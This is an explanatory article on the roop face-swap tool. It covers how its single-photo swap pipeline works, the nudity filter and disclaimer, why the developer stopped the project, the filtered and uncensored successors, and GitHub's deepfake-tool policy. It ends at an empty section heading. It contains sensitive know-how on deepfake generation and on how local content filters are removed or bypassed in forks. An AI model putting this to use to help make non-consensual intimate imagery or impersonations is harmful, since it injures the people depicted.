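# The roop face-swap tool: its discontinuation in 2023 and the copies that outlived it

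## How roop put one person's face on another from a single photo

Roop was a free program that used a single photo to put one person's face on another person in a video. A developer known as s0md3v published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 28 May 2023 and stopped developing it later that year. In a notice that survives in a copy of *Roop*, s0md3v first cited a breach of trust and software "with such ethical issues". Later, s0md3v cited only a lack of interest and time. The program still ran, and other people carried on with copies and successors of it.

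A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) defines the word more widely, as "believable media generated by a deep neural network", which includes media showing invented people. A face swap is a deepfake that replaces the face in a picture or video with someone else's and keeps the original pose and expression. The inserted face is the source face, and the picture or video that receives it is the target. If a user puts an actor's face on a dancer in a clip, the actor's photo supplies the source face and the clip is the target. The dancer still turns and smiles at the same moments, but with the actor's features.

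Each GitHub project is kept in a repository, an online folder that holds its code, history and documentation. A maintainer controls what goes into the repository and describes the project in the README, the text visitors see first. Anyone with an account can make a fork, which is their own copy of the repository that they can change. By May 2025, the repository of s0md3v's *Roop* (2023) had 6,742 forks and 29,760 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks.

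An AI model needs code to run it, but its model weights determine what it does. These weights are a file of numbers that the model's makers produce by training it on examples. s0md3v wrote code for roop, but the weights that swapped the faces came from InsightFace, a face-analysis project.

### The older method: one network for each pair of people

At the end of 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. The network this user published became the basis of the open-source tools that followed. Mirsky and Lee describe it as having one encoder and two decoders. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short numerical code, and a decoder rebuilds a picture from such a code. Both decoders share the encoder, but one is trained only on person S and the other only on person T.

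Training pushes the network towards De_s(En(x_s)) = x_s and De_t(En(x_t)) = x_t, where x_s and x_t are pictures of the two people, S and T, En is the shared encoder, and De_s and De_t are the decoders for each person. To swap the faces, the user encodes a picture of T and decodes it with the decoder for S, which gives De_s(En(x_t)). This works because the shared encoder has to represent both people in the same way. Its code ends up carrying mostly pose and expression, and each decoder adds the appearance of the person it was trained on.

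DeepFaceLab and faceswap, two popular free tools, both descend from this design. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFaceLab*, set out three phases of work:

- extraction, in which the program finds, aligns and cuts out the faces from two videos, one of each person;
- training, in which the network learns those two faces;
- conversion, in which the program fits the generated faces back into the frames, matches skin colour, blends the edges and sharpens the result.

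They advise that larger sets of images generally give better results. For a comparison with other methods, they limited training to an average of three hours on one gaming graphics card and used a lightweight model that produced faces only 96 pixels square. A user who then wanted a third person's face had to train again.

The older method required plenty of footage of the person whose face was to go in, a decent graphics card and some patience. It could produce very good swaps, and Petrov and colleagues claimed cinema quality for the best of them. That was never a level at which roop competed, and an early README for roop acknowledged that better deepfake software already existed. However, roop removed the need for the footage and the training.

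### From one photo to a finished video

*Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (Dehghani and Saberi, 2025) distinguishes one-to-one models, which tie one specific identity to another, from many-to-many models, which can handle any pair. DeepFaceLab is one-to-one, while roop relied on a many-to-many model called inswapper, which InsightFace distributes as inswapper_128.onnx. InsightFace trained the model in advance, so users don't have to train their own. According to Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub*, a report on one of roop's successors, the AI works from a single picture because its training data held millions of facial images. The model has already learned how faces vary in general, so one photo is enough to place a new face within that variation.

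Roop first looked for a face in the source photo and stopped if it found none. It then split the target video into still frames and saved each as an image file. A detector from InsightFace located the face in every frame, and software then turned and scaled the face so that the eyes and mouth were in the positions the swapping model required. By default roop swapped one face per frame. Users could also have it swap every face, and later versions could follow one chosen person through a scene with several people.

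The source photo took a different route. InsightFace's face-recognition model turned it into an identity vector, a list of 512 numbers that describes whose face it is. Recognition models of this type learn to give nearly the same numbers for two photos of one person, whatever the lighting or expression, and that is exactly what a swap requires: the looks of the source person without the particular smile in the photo. The GitHub user somanchiu, who set out to rebuild inswapper in *ReSwapper*, documents the arithmetic. The program multiplies the vector e by a fixed matrix M stored inside inswapper and rescales the result to length one:

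v = eM / ‖eM‖

The vector v is the only information about the source person that inswapper receives; it never gets the photo. somanchiu adds that the same numbers can be used to measure how alike two faces are, as face recognition normally does. Inswapper has to be used with its matching recognition model, and InsightFace warns in its documentation that vectors from any other model give abnormal results.

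Inswapper takes two inputs, the vector v and the aligned target face, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. It redraws the face at the same size, changing the features to fit v while keeping the target's pose, expression and lighting. The software then scales and rotates the new face back to the target's original size and angle, and blends it into the frame.

The user could then switch on a sharpening step, which ran another ready-made model, GFPGAN. Finally, roop joined the frames back into a video and restored the original sound.

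Roop processed each frame independently. DeepFaceLab, by contrast, has an option to smooth the positions of facial features across neighbouring frames to keep the face steady. Roop's simpler approach made it easy to divide the frames among several processor cores, but it probably made the face less steady.

A 30-second clip at 30 frames per second has 900 frames, so roop had to run inswapper 900 times to swap one face that was in view throughout. Swapping two such faces took 1,800 runs. The identity vector stayed the same in every run because it came from the same source photo.

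If the face in the clip is 400 pixels wide, the software must enlarge the model's 128-pixel-wide output about 3.1 times in each direction. The enlarged square has 160,000 pixels, about ten for each of the 16,384 the model generated. Plain enlargement makes the face look soft beside the sharper hair and background.

roop therefore used GFPGAN version 1.4 to sharpen the face. This model handles faces at 512 by 512 pixels, according to the specifications in mlx-community's *GFPGANv1.4-fp32 (MLX)*, a conversion for Apple computers. That is more than enough for a face of 400 pixels. But GFPGAN has no access to the source photo either, so the lashes and skin texture it adds are plausible guesses, which it has to make again for each of the 900 frames in the 30-second clip.

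### A thin wrapper around someone else's model

s0md3v invented very little of this. The function that swaps a face in roop's code is one line long. It passes the frame, the target face and the source face to InsightFace's library and returns the result. InsightFace announced "single line code for facial identity swapping" on 28 November 2022, exactly six months before s0md3v created the roop repository. The model weights were in a separate file, and early versions of roop quit at start-up if they could not find it.

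s0md3v and the other contributors added everything around that line: video and sound handling, support for several makes of graphics card, and a small window in which the user chose a face, chose a target and clicked "Start". These additions took real work and made face swapping accessible to people who would never have called a Python library themselves. InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025) lists roop among the first easy-to-use implementations of inswapper. s0md3v credited InsightFace in the README for "a well-made library and models".

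Because of this division of labour, s0md3v's decisions could affect only the convenient packaging. The face-swapping itself depended on a file that InsightFace had made, and any other programmer could package that file in the same way.

### Licence, disclaimer and nudity filter

s0md3v released the code under the GPL-3.0, a widely used open-source licence. It lets anyone copy, change and pass on a program, on condition that whoever distributes a changed version also publishes its source code under the same licence. The permission is irrevocable for people who keep to the terms, so s0md3v had no legal means of calling copies back. The licence did not reach the model, however. In the README s0md3v pointed out that third-party components came with terms of their own, and InsightFace allows the use of its models only for non-commercial research.

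The early README was brief and cheerful. After two sentences on what the program does, s0md3v added, "That's it, that's the software." It didn't mention misuse, but s0md3v soon added a disclaimer calling roop an experiment and a purely educational project. The disclaimer required users to get consent from the people whose faces they used and forbade them to hide that a video was a deepfake when they posted it. The final version was more corporate in tone. It described roop as a help to artists, with character animation and clothing models as examples, and still asked users to "get consent and clearly label deepfakes when sharing". It also disclaimed all liability for what users did.

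These were only requests. The program did not prompt users to confirm that the person in the photo had agreed, and it did not add a label to the finished video.

The nudity filter was the only safeguard in the code itself. The technique began with pornographic swaps, so the filter's purpose is clear. The general term for the harm is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. Mirsky and Lee describe the typical case, in which an attacker puts a victim's face on the body of a pornographic actress to humiliate or blackmail them.

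Before swapping any faces, roop ran the target image or video through a classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories. For a still image, the classifier estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the picture was pornographic. For a video, it scored a sample of the frames. If any score exceeded a threshold, roop quit without producing anything. The threshold was 0.7 in an early version and 0.85 in a later one, which let more borderline material through and presumably also blocked fewer harmless pictures, such as beach scenes. At first, roop displayed a false explanation for the refusal, that it could not locate the face, and advised the user to make sure that the person in the target was not wearing skin-coloured clothes. The developers later dropped this message.

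Roop borrowed its classifier as well as its swapping model. The classifier came from *Open-NSFW 2*, the GitHub user bhky's reimplementation of a model that Yahoo had released and then discontinued. Yahoo's developers deliberately limited their model to pornographic images because, as they explain in the *open nsfw* documentation, what counts as unsuitable is subjective and depends on context.

Roop's filter could detect only nudity in the target image or video. It did not check the source photo, and it could not determine whose face was in it or whether that person had consented. A clip that made a politician appear to say something they had never said would pass if it contained no nudity. So would a consensual comedy sketch, which was probably closer to how most people used the tool.

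The filter also ran entirely on the user's own machine, so no one else could see what a user tried to make or block repeat offenders. The check was part of roop's open Python code, which the GPL gave every user the right to change. It could stop people who used roop unmodified, but s0md3v had only the disclaimer against anyone willing to edit the code.

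## Why s0md3v stopped the project and what stopping changed

s0md3v gave two explanations for stopping, one after the other, in the same place at the top of roop's README. The first was specific. s0md3v wrote that "a developer with write access to the code" had put a "problematic video" into the project's documentation while s0md3v was taking a break in July and August 2023. It went unnoticed for two weeks, until someone contacted s0md3v about the project. s0md3v called this "a complete breach of trust" and, lacking both time and interest, declined to go on supervising "a software with such ethical issues". s0md3v did not name the developer or describe the video.

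By June 2024 s0md3v had replaced the earlier notice with a shorter one. It no longer mentioned the break, the video or the breach of trust, and "a software with such ethical issues" had become "this software". The only remaining explanation was a lack of interest and time. s0md3v kept the thanks to contributors and the assurance that people could still use roop word for word, and added that "it still works". The README also no longer linked to roop's chat server, where volunteers had helped people install the program.

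By s0md3v's account, a collaborator's conduct inside the project triggered the decision to archive roop, but that account comes from one side only. Retellings often say instead that s0md3v archived it because users were making harmful deepfakes. s0md3v cited no case of such misuse but may well have had it in mind, since "such ethical issues" refers to the software and not just to one video.

### Discontinued, but not archived

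The video went up during the break and stayed unnoticed for two weeks, so s0md3v must have heard about it by mid-September 2023. The first notice was in the README by 4 December, when Lev1s (2023), a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uploaded a copy that included it.

Archiving is a separate step that makes a GitHub repository read-only and adds a banner with the date. It blocks pushes (uploads of changes) and new issues (users' reports and requests). Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, recorded a last push to roop on 19 August 2024, so the repository was still open to changes that day, about a year after the break. It was probably still open in mid-2025, because the number of open issues rose from 9 in May of that year to 11 in a later record from Ecosyste.ms.

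ToolJunction's *Top 10 Roop Alternatives in 2026* (2026) dates the archiving to March 2026. ToolJunction is a software directory, and its date is weak evidence without confirmation from GitHub, so "discontinued" is a safer word than "archived". Even if the date is right, s0md3v had stopped work more than two years earlier.

### Conviction or fatigue

s0md3v may have stopped on principle, and the first notice is the best evidence for it. People who are just tired of a hobby project don't usually cite ethics in public as their reason for quitting. s0md3v had also shown some concern earlier, with the nudity filter and the request for consent, and the announcement came within months of the discovery.

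s0md3v's later work on a second face swapper, sd-webui-roop, is hard to reconcile with an objection to face swapping itself. The tool worked inside a popular interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion and gave the person in a generated picture the face from a photo the user supplied. s0md3v had created it on 17 June 2023, three weeks after roop. The change history beside its README, *roop for StableDiffusion* (2023), includes a change on 18 November 2023 and another on 4 December, when s0md3v accepted a contributor's fix to the installation script. Lev1s uploaded the notice ending roop the same day. Ecosyste.ms lists a last push to sd-webui-roop on 1 April 2024.

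The December fix was small, but it was meant to make a face swapper easier to install. In the same README, s0md3v promised to keep developing the project "in the positive direction" and said it might be shut down or include watermarks if the law required it.

Plenty of evidence also suggests that s0md3v found the upkeep tiresome. s0md3v, who signs code changes as Somdev Sangwan, had started roop as a hobby project to learn about AI. The day after its release, Sangwan (2023) told users not to report installation problems and to "use google for help". The instructions for sd-webui-roop included the line "Google your errors." On the donation page *Become a sponsor to Somdev Sangwan*, Sangwan counted more than 50 free programs written since 2017 and hoped for $1,000 a month to quit a job and do open source full time. In June 2024, that page listed roop with 25,429 stars and the next most popular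 program, a tool for testing websites called Arjun, with 4,937.

The two readings can be reconciled, because s0md3v joined them in one sentence of the first notice, about having no interest or time to oversee software with ethical problems. A maintainer can leave most hobby programs with a collaborator for two months and return to a few bugs at worst, but s0md3v returned to a breach of trust. On this view, the ethical problem was real and mattered mainly because it made roop much more work to supervise. That would also explain why s0md3v could drop roop and still fix an installer for sd-webui-roop, if nothing similar had happened there.

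The second notice slightly weakens the case that s0md3v stopped for ethical reasons, since s0md3v removed the ethical reason from it. But people take down public accusations for many reasons, and s0md3v did not explain the rewrite.

### What stayed online

Roop had spread long before the notice. On 4 June 2023, one week after release, Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023) listed it with 8,281 stars and 932 forks. The counts kept rising after s0md3v stopped:

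| Date | Stars | Forks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 June 2023 | 8,281 | 932 |
| June 2024 | 25,429 | – |
| May 2025 | 29,760 | 6,742 |
| mid-2025 | 30,054 | 6,814 |

More than 4,300 people starred roop in the eleven months to May 2025, while its page opened with a notice that the project was over. Star and fork counts don't measure use, since people can star a project without ever running it and many forks are copies that nobody touches again, but they show that people kept finding roop and thought it worth keeping. Someone also registered it on SourceForge (2024), another host for free software, on 3 September 2024, two weeks after the last recorded push.

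When s0md3v stopped the project, roop's maintenance ended. Roop depends on other people's libraries, and as those change, an unmaintained program usually becomes harder to install, which puts off beginners first. This happens slowly, though, and the owner of any fork can publish a repaired version.

The forks kept s0md3v's words as well as the code. In September 2026, one fork with four stars still displayed s0md3v's first notice, more than two years after s0md3v had removed it from the original page.

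### Deletion and the case of DeepNude

s0md3v could have deleted the repository. That would have removed the best-known download page and broken every link to it. But GitHub leaves existing forks in place when the owner of a public repository deletes it, and there were 932 of those after a single week.

In 2019, the makers of DeepNude tried to do more than stop development. Their $50 app turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. They withdrew it within days of a June report by the news site Motherboard. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," they wrote, as BBC News' *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* (2019) reported. They promised refunds, ruled out further versions and withdrew everyone's right to use the app. The GPL prevented s0md3v from withdrawing people's right to use roop.

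Copies of DeepNude spread anyway. After installation, the app downloaded its trained model, three files totalling 2.1 gigabytes, from a rented server. That server went offline, which could have crippled new installations, but the copies on file-sharing networks included the model files, according to The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019). Programmers apparently fixed bugs and removed the watermarks that labelled the pictures as fake. One chat server for people who wanted the app had more than 20,000 members. Other programmers decompiled the app, turning the finished program back into readable code, and posted their own versions on GitHub.

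GitHub took some of these down. A spokesperson cited in Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019) said the company does not monitor uploads proactively but investigates reports of abuse. Motherboard found that at least one of the removed projects was a reimplementation, not the original app. Copies kept circulating elsewhere, as DeepNude's makers had expected. In a statement quoted in Thalen's *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos* (2019), they wrote, "Surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web," and added that they didn't want to be the ones selling it.

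These reports show that deleting a program cannot take back the copies already in circulation, but they are much weaker evidence that deletion has no effect. The journalists wrote within weeks of the withdrawal, and they looked for copies and found them. They had no way to count the people who gave up after finding the official site closed. Someone mildly curious may not have bothered with a cracked copy, especially since some contained malware.

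Deleting roop would probably have achieved less than taking down DeepNude did. DeepNude's makers had kept their code secret, so others had to reverse-engineer the app to rebuild it. s0md3v had published roop's code from the start, with permission to copy it, and the model roop used belonged to InsightFace.

### Staying on to police the project

s0md3v could also have stayed and tried to keep both contributors and users in line. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, studied people who were attempting this. They interviewed eleven members of an open-source deepfake project, among them developers, moderators and users, and also observed its chat rooms and its work on GitHub. Most interviews lasted about an hour. Widder and colleagues leave the project unnamed. They picked it because it had taken an unusually public stand against uses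 such as non-consensual pornography. Like roop, it was under the GPL.

Its leaders felt the licence left them very little control. "There is no takesies-backsies," one contributor said of the GPL. They had discussed adding a watermark and a pornography filter, but decided against both. Anyone could remove them from the code, and one leader feared that a filter would make matters worse because users would move to an unfiltered fork and leave the community that had rules and moderators.

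roop's developers did build in a filter, and a fork called nsfw-roop did appear, which *roop-cam Discussions* lists as the parent of a further fork. So the leader's worry was reasonable. Another participant in the study disagreed with it, however, and argued that technical restrictions "would stop a lot of people already". People who want to make pornography, on this argument, are mostly not interested in how the software works, and only very good programmers could take the restriction out. Widder and colleagues are sympathetic to this. They hold that a tool's design makes some uses more or less likely even when it can't rule them out.

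The participant's argument holds only if each user has to remove the filter themselves. Once one programmer publishes a fork without it, everyone else can find that copy with a search engine. A filter in an open-source program therefore works best while the original is much easier to find than the altered copies. Nobody in the study had measured how many would-be misusers it stops in that case.

The leaders' main response to pornographic use was to refuse help. They banned people who asked how to make pornographic deepfakes, and described this partly as a choice about their own unpaid work. One admitted the weakness of this approach, that people with such aims wouldn't mention them. Another sometimes saw signs of pornographic use in crash reports but ignored them because the reports helped fix bugs.

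Outside pressure seems to have influenced the leaders more than the licence debate did. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login. One leader said that the project's public ethics statement was a response to being delisted and blocked. Adopting a code of conduct was one of GitHub's conditions for removing the login requirement. Widder and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish clear policies on harmful uses and enforce them consistently. They also want researchers to study licences that restrict unethical uses, and suggest that platforms such as GitHub tell developers about them. s0md3v would have had to choose such a licence early, because versions already published would have stayed available under the GPL.

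The study covers eleven volunteers from one conscientious project, so it can show how maintainers reason about misuse but not whether the bans reduced it. It still gives a fair idea of the job s0md3v would have been taking on: moderating a chat server, judging strangers' intentions and answering to platforms, for a program with far more users than a hobbyist could watch.

A written warning takes far less effort, and many developers do nothing more. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, collected 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face and used keywords to find those that discussed ethics. Because so many projects had copied the same passages, the researchers kept only one text from each group of near-identical ones. In the 265 documents they analysed, developers mostly described risks and restricted how people might use a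 model. Advice on reducing the risks was scarce and rarely concrete enough to act on.

roop's disclaimer is of this kind, and s0md3v used much the same wording for sd-webui-roop. The filter was a concrete measure, which puts roop ahead of many of the projects in the sample. But Gao and colleagues studied what developers write, and whether users obey it is another matter. The disclaimer in an abandoned fork still asks for consent, with no maintainer there to ban anyone who ignores the request.

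### Archiving or handing over

Archiving roop in 2023 would have differed little from what s0md3v did. It would have closed the issue list and made it clearer to visitors that the project had ended, but the code would have been just as easy to copy.

Handing the repository to someone else was the only way to keep the original page active without s0md3v. A good successor could have maintained the filter and kept rejecting bad contributions. But s0md3v would have had to find someone to trust just after a person with write access had broken s0md3v's trust. A careless or unscrupulous successor would have inherited roop's name, incoming links and large following, and could have removed the filter for everyone who downloaded from the official page.

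s0md3v kept the repository but left it idle, withholding further work and the use of that page. Those were about the only things s0md3v could still withhold. FaceFusion and the other successors had to attract their own users, but they could start from roop's published code and use the same model.

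## The successors on GitHub and GitHub's rule on deepfake tools

Deep-Live-Cam, a face swapper built on s0md3v's code, had 39,728 stars on GitHub by November 2024, about 10,000 more than roop had half a year later. It is the largest of four successors that other people developed. All four can run the same InsightFace model, inswapper, but their maintainers handled sexual content very differently.

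| Successor | Maintainer | Repository created | Link to roop | Sexual content | Licence | Stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| roop-unleashed | C0untFloyd | 8 June 2023 | fork of roop | "uncensored" | AGPL-3.0 | 2,416 (December 2024) |
| ReActor | Gourieff | 17 June 2023 or later | fork of sd-webui-roop | no filter at first, filter added later | – | about 1,780 (one version only) |
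| FaceFusion | Henry Ruhs | 17 August 2023 | founded by a roop contributor | refused | OpenRAIL-AS | 22,756 (May 2025) |
| Deep-Live-Cam | hacksider | 24 September 2023 | built on roop's code | refused | AGPL-3.0 | 39,728 (November 2024) |

### Which successors came before the notice

According to Ecosyste.ms, C0untFloyd forked roop eleven days after its release. The fork, roop-unleashed, was at one point called roop-extended. It can't have been a response to s0md3v's decision to stop, because s0md3v's break began weeks later.

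Ruhs created FaceFusion's repository on 17 August, probably before s0md3v posted the first notice, because the notice describes a break "in July-Aug 2023" as already over. But Ruhs was a leading contributor to roop and could have known about the trouble before the public did. Deep-Live-Cam's repository dates from late September, which could be before or after the notice.

The page *sd-webui-reactor Discussions* shows ReActor as a fork of a different project, the second face swapper sd-webui-roop. s0md3v was still patching sd-webui-roop in December 2023, so Gourieff had no need to replace an abandoned project.

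At least one successor, and probably two, existed before s0md3v announced the discontinuation, so even an immediate shutdown would have come too late to prevent them.

### What they took from roop

GitHub labels a repository as a fork only if its owner created it with the site's fork function. A repository made by uploading the same code separately gets no label. Ecosyste.ms's record shows no fork label for Deep-Live-Cam, but hacksider's README credits s0md3v as "the base author of the code".

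According to Ecosyste.ms, FaceFusion has no fork label either, so the missing label doesn't show whether Ruhs wrote a new program or reused parts of roop. The licence is weak evidence of a rewrite, because changed versions of roop must stay under its GPL and FaceFusion has a different licence. But FaceFusion could also include roop code that Ruhs wrote, which Ruhs was free to relicense, or code whose authors agreed to the change.

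OpenRAIL-AS is one of the Responsible AI Licenses, which let people reuse software but forbid a list of harmful uses. Widder and colleagues had wanted researchers to study such licences. The AGPL, which covers roop-unleashed and Deep-Live-Cam, is closely related to roop's licence. It forbids no particular use, but it extends the duty to share source code to people who run a modified version as an online service.

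Ruhs also makes money from face swapping. FaceFusion's README says installation "needs technical skills" and directs beginners to installers for Windows and macOS. The program is free, but the installers require a one-time payment, according to *Henry Ruhs*, a profile on Product Hunt, a site where developers launch products. hacksider also offers ready-built versions of Deep-Live-Cam for people who can't or don't want to install it by hand. Beginners who download one of these lose little if roop gets harder to install without a maintainer.

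### Opposite choices about the filter

FaceFusion refuses sexual material. In its *FAQ*, the developers explain why the program stops after analysing a file: "We don't allow NSFW content due to ethical considerations." NSFW ("not safe for work") usually refers to nudity or sex.

hacksider describes a broader check in Deep-Live-Cam, covering nudity, graphic content and sensitive material such as war footage. The credits, however, include thanks to a user called GosuDRM for "the open version of roop". Roop was already open source, so "open" presumably means unfiltered. If so, hacksider started from a copy without the filter and put one back.

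By contrast, in early 2025 the first line of C0untFloyd's README for roop-unleashed offered "Uncensored Deepfakes for images and videos without training". C0untFloyd had also added many features unrelated to nudity, including batch processing, masks for objects in front of a face, and webcam output, so people had other reasons to choose roop-unleashed. Gourieff at first advertised ReActor's lack of a filter as a feature, on the view that mature people could judge right and wrong for themselves and that filters wouldn't help the rest.

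After s0md3v left, each of the four maintainers decided separately whether to include a filter. At least two chose not to, so anyone determined to make sexual swaps could use their versions.

For casual users, the popular programs probably matter more. FaceFusion and Deep-Live-Cam together had about 62,000 stars, compared with roughly 4,200 for roop-unleashed and the one version of ReActor in the table. The comparison is rough, because the counts come from different dates and Deep-Live-Cam became well known largely through press coverage in August 2024. It may also understate demand for unfiltered tools, because stars are publicly linked to the user's account and people who want a program for pornography have a good reason not to leave one.

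The maintainers C0untFloyd, Gourieff and hacksider all kept the requests for consent and labelling from s0md3v's disclaimer, in nearly the same words. The disclaimer appeared in both filtered and unfiltered programs, so a reader could learn very little from it about how a program would behave.

### Evidence of misuse

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) examines the software used to make synthetic NCII of adults. It describes open-source face swappers and nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people with no technical skill make such images within minutes. The open-source tools it names are DeepFaceLab, DeepNude and FaceSwap. It does not mention roop or any of the four successors.

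The paper gives no grounds for either clearing or blaming roop. A short paper can't list every tool, and roop's output carries no label showing which program made it. The paper's figures for abuse, such as the 35,545 images of 26 members of the US Congress that Ding and Suresh cite, cover deepfakes in general and don't show how many came from roop or its successors.

Deep-Live-Cam swaps faces in live webcam video. The user picks a photo and a camera, clicks "Live" and appears on screen with someone else's face. hacksider's README lists press headlines about the program, including one saying that it "raises alarms about the future of identity theft". The headlines warn of what people might do with it, but none reports an actual fraud. A nudity check would not stop such a fraud, since a person impersonating someone on a video call is normally dressed.

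hacksider's own examples are milder, but one of them sits awkwardly with the disclaimer. The README suggests using the program to "surprise people on Omegle", a site that paired strangers for video chats. It's a prank, and it works only if the stranger doesn't know about the face swap. Elsewhere in the same README, hacksider tells users to label deepfakes clearly when they share them online.

Labels do even less against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Ding and Suresh point out that many of these images damage the victim's health, reputation and relationships even though they are obviously fake or carry a watermark. They cite a survey-based study in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make people judge them as less wrong. The request for consent is therefore the part of s0md3v's disclaimer that matters for sexual images.

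### GitHub's rule

GitHub could act against a project without its maintainer's agreement, and campaigners wanted it to. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), an American campaign group, complained to the company about several kinds of project, including the Stable Diffusion interface in which ReActor runs. According to the group, GitHub had suspended that interface in late 2022 over links to files that helped people make sexual images of apparent minors, and reinstated it after the links were removed.

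On 18 April 2024, GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* proposed banning tools built to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or disinformation. The ban would also cover any project whose maintainers "promote, support, or suggest in any way" that people use synthetic media for these purposes. GitHub cited that year's elections and several prominent cases of sexual deepfakes as its reasons.

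GitHub modelled the rule on its malware policy. The company lets security researchers publish code that exploits a flaw, because others can study it and build defences, but removes projects that people are using in active attacks. It wanted to treat deepfake tools the same way and allow those with legitimate or general uses.

Users had 30 days to comment, and the discussion is public in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. One user asked whether the ban would cover Stable Diffusion, and argued that exempting it would make the ban largely ineffective because so many people use it to make deepfakes. A GitHub employee confirmed that the ban would not cover general-purpose tools. The employee said it targeted tools made specifically for non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation, and that removing these would "significantly limit the availability of tools configured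 for harm to a mass audience".

Another user asked what would happen if a tool "simply markets itself as something else", as shops do when they sell sex toys as massage wands. After both comments, the employee wrote that GitHub would look at a project's context as well as its stated purpose, but the maintainer writes most of that context.

The rule took effect after the comment period closed on 20 May 2024. GitHub has since widened it. A proposal that GitHub employee jessephus (2025) posted on 16 September 2025 gave synthetic media and AI tools their own policy and extended it to child sexual abuse material and terrorist content.

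The current rule also spells out how GitHub judges a project. Moderators may consider:

- how the maintainers have configured it;
- how they market it;
- what they write in the README and other documentation;
- which outside sites they link to;
- what kind of support they give users.

They can also consider any other fact that suggests the project is likely to further a banned use. The collaborator's "problematic video" was in roop's documentation. Depending on what it showed, a video like that could count against a whole project, even if the maintainer had never seen it. This gives maintainers who share write access another reason to check what collaborators publish.

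### The dispute over DeepFaceLab

GitHub's best-documented use of the rule concerns links. In the comment thread, DeepFaceLab's maintainer, iperov, wrote that the repository would be "removed in 3 days", although it contained no direct links to intimate content. iperov warned that such removals would make deepfake researchers and developers "go underground", which would leave people who build deepfake detectors without training data. iperov had spent several years on an improvement to face replacement and now intended to give it only to "VIP customers".

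A GitHub employee replied that the company didn't want to drive out this kind of research. GitHub had approached iperov in a "spirit of cooperation" and would let DeepFaceLab stay if it made a few changes, with more time to make them if necessary. From then on, GitHub expected projects not to link to sites that promote and distribute non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

The links led to mrdeepfakes.com, then the biggest deepfake pornography site. iperov objected that they went only to the site's forum, that the rule's wording could cover even Photoshop, and that nothing guaranteed the repository would survive a later policy.

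iperov's argument about research has some force, since detectors do need examples from current tools. But GitHub hadn't asked for any change to the code. It had asked iperov to stop sending visitors to a pornography site, and a researcher could study DeepFaceLab equally well without those links. The threat to withhold the new work is more of a cost, if iperov carried it out. It would have kept the improvement from researchers and from most would-be abusers alike.

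It is unclear what happened to the DeepFaceLab repository afterwards. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* said in October 2024 that GitHub had removed it. But in April 2025, Ding and Suresh called DeepFaceLab the most popular NCII generator on GitHub and reported that it had 17,200 stars. A repository keeps its page and stars when it is archived but loses them when it is removed, so their figure suggests that DeepFaceLab was still visible, though they may have copied the number earlier.

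MrDeepFakes later went offline. Its operators blamed data loss and a "critical service provider" that had permanently withdrawn its service, according to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*. 404 Media could not establish which provider had withdrawn or why. Companies that a website like this depends on can cut it off, whereas DeepFaceLab's users had the program on their own computers.

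### A filtered and an "uncensored" face swapper

Suppose two face swappers run the same model. The first refuses nude targets, and its maintainer presents it as a tool for artists and asks users to get consent. This tool passes on every factor GitHub lists. The second has no filter, and its maintainer advertises "uncensored deepfakes", so its configuration and marketing count against it.

A moderator could reasonably remove the second maintainer's project, even if its README asked for consent and linked to no pornography. The maintainer could point out that GitHub's staff had said the rule generally allows uncensored AI models and research on them. But a face swapper puts real people into pictures, so "uncensored" is hard to read there as anything but an offer of sexual pictures, and the rule covers projects that merely "suggest" such a use.

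roop-unleashed fits that description closely, yet its README still had the word "uncensored" at the start of January 2025, more than seven months after the rule took effect. Perhaps nobody had reported it, or a moderator had accepted it. GitHub hosted 518 million projects by its own count in 2025, and a search for "deepfake" gave Ding and Suresh about 7,200. Judging even those in context, one at a time, would be a lot of work.

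ReActor provides the clearest sign of enforcement against one of roop's descendants. Gourieff made a version of it for ComfyUI, a program in which users build an image generator out of connected parts. In a later README, preserved in ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI?*, Gourieff calls this version "SFW-Friendly" and says it is based on "blocked ReActor". The list of changes includes a nudity detector "to not violate GitHub rules". Gourieff doesn't say who blocked the earlier version, but it was probably GitHub.

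The block probably came in 2025. The earlier ComfyUI version had about 1,780 stars and was last recorded as updated on 6 January 2025, according to RunComfy's *ReActor Node for ComfyUI*. By late 2025, the filtered edition for the other Stable Diffusion interfaces had 263 stars, according to SourcePulse's *sd-webui-reactor-sfw*. These are different editions, so the difference in stars doesn't measure how many users Gourieff lost because of the block. But a project does lose its stars and incoming links when it has to move to a new address.

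If GitHub was behind the block, it got a maintainer who had rejected filters on principle to add one, which s0md3v could not have done by stopping work or by asking. As with roop, the copies people already had still worked, and a programmer could remove the new detector. But people looking for ReActor on GitHub, the mass audience the company had said it wanted to protect, would now find the filtered edition first.

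GitHub's control also stopped at its own site. For the extra model files that ReActor could use, Gourieff's README sent users to Hugging Face.

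## Copies on Hugging Face: the face-swap model and the hosted apps

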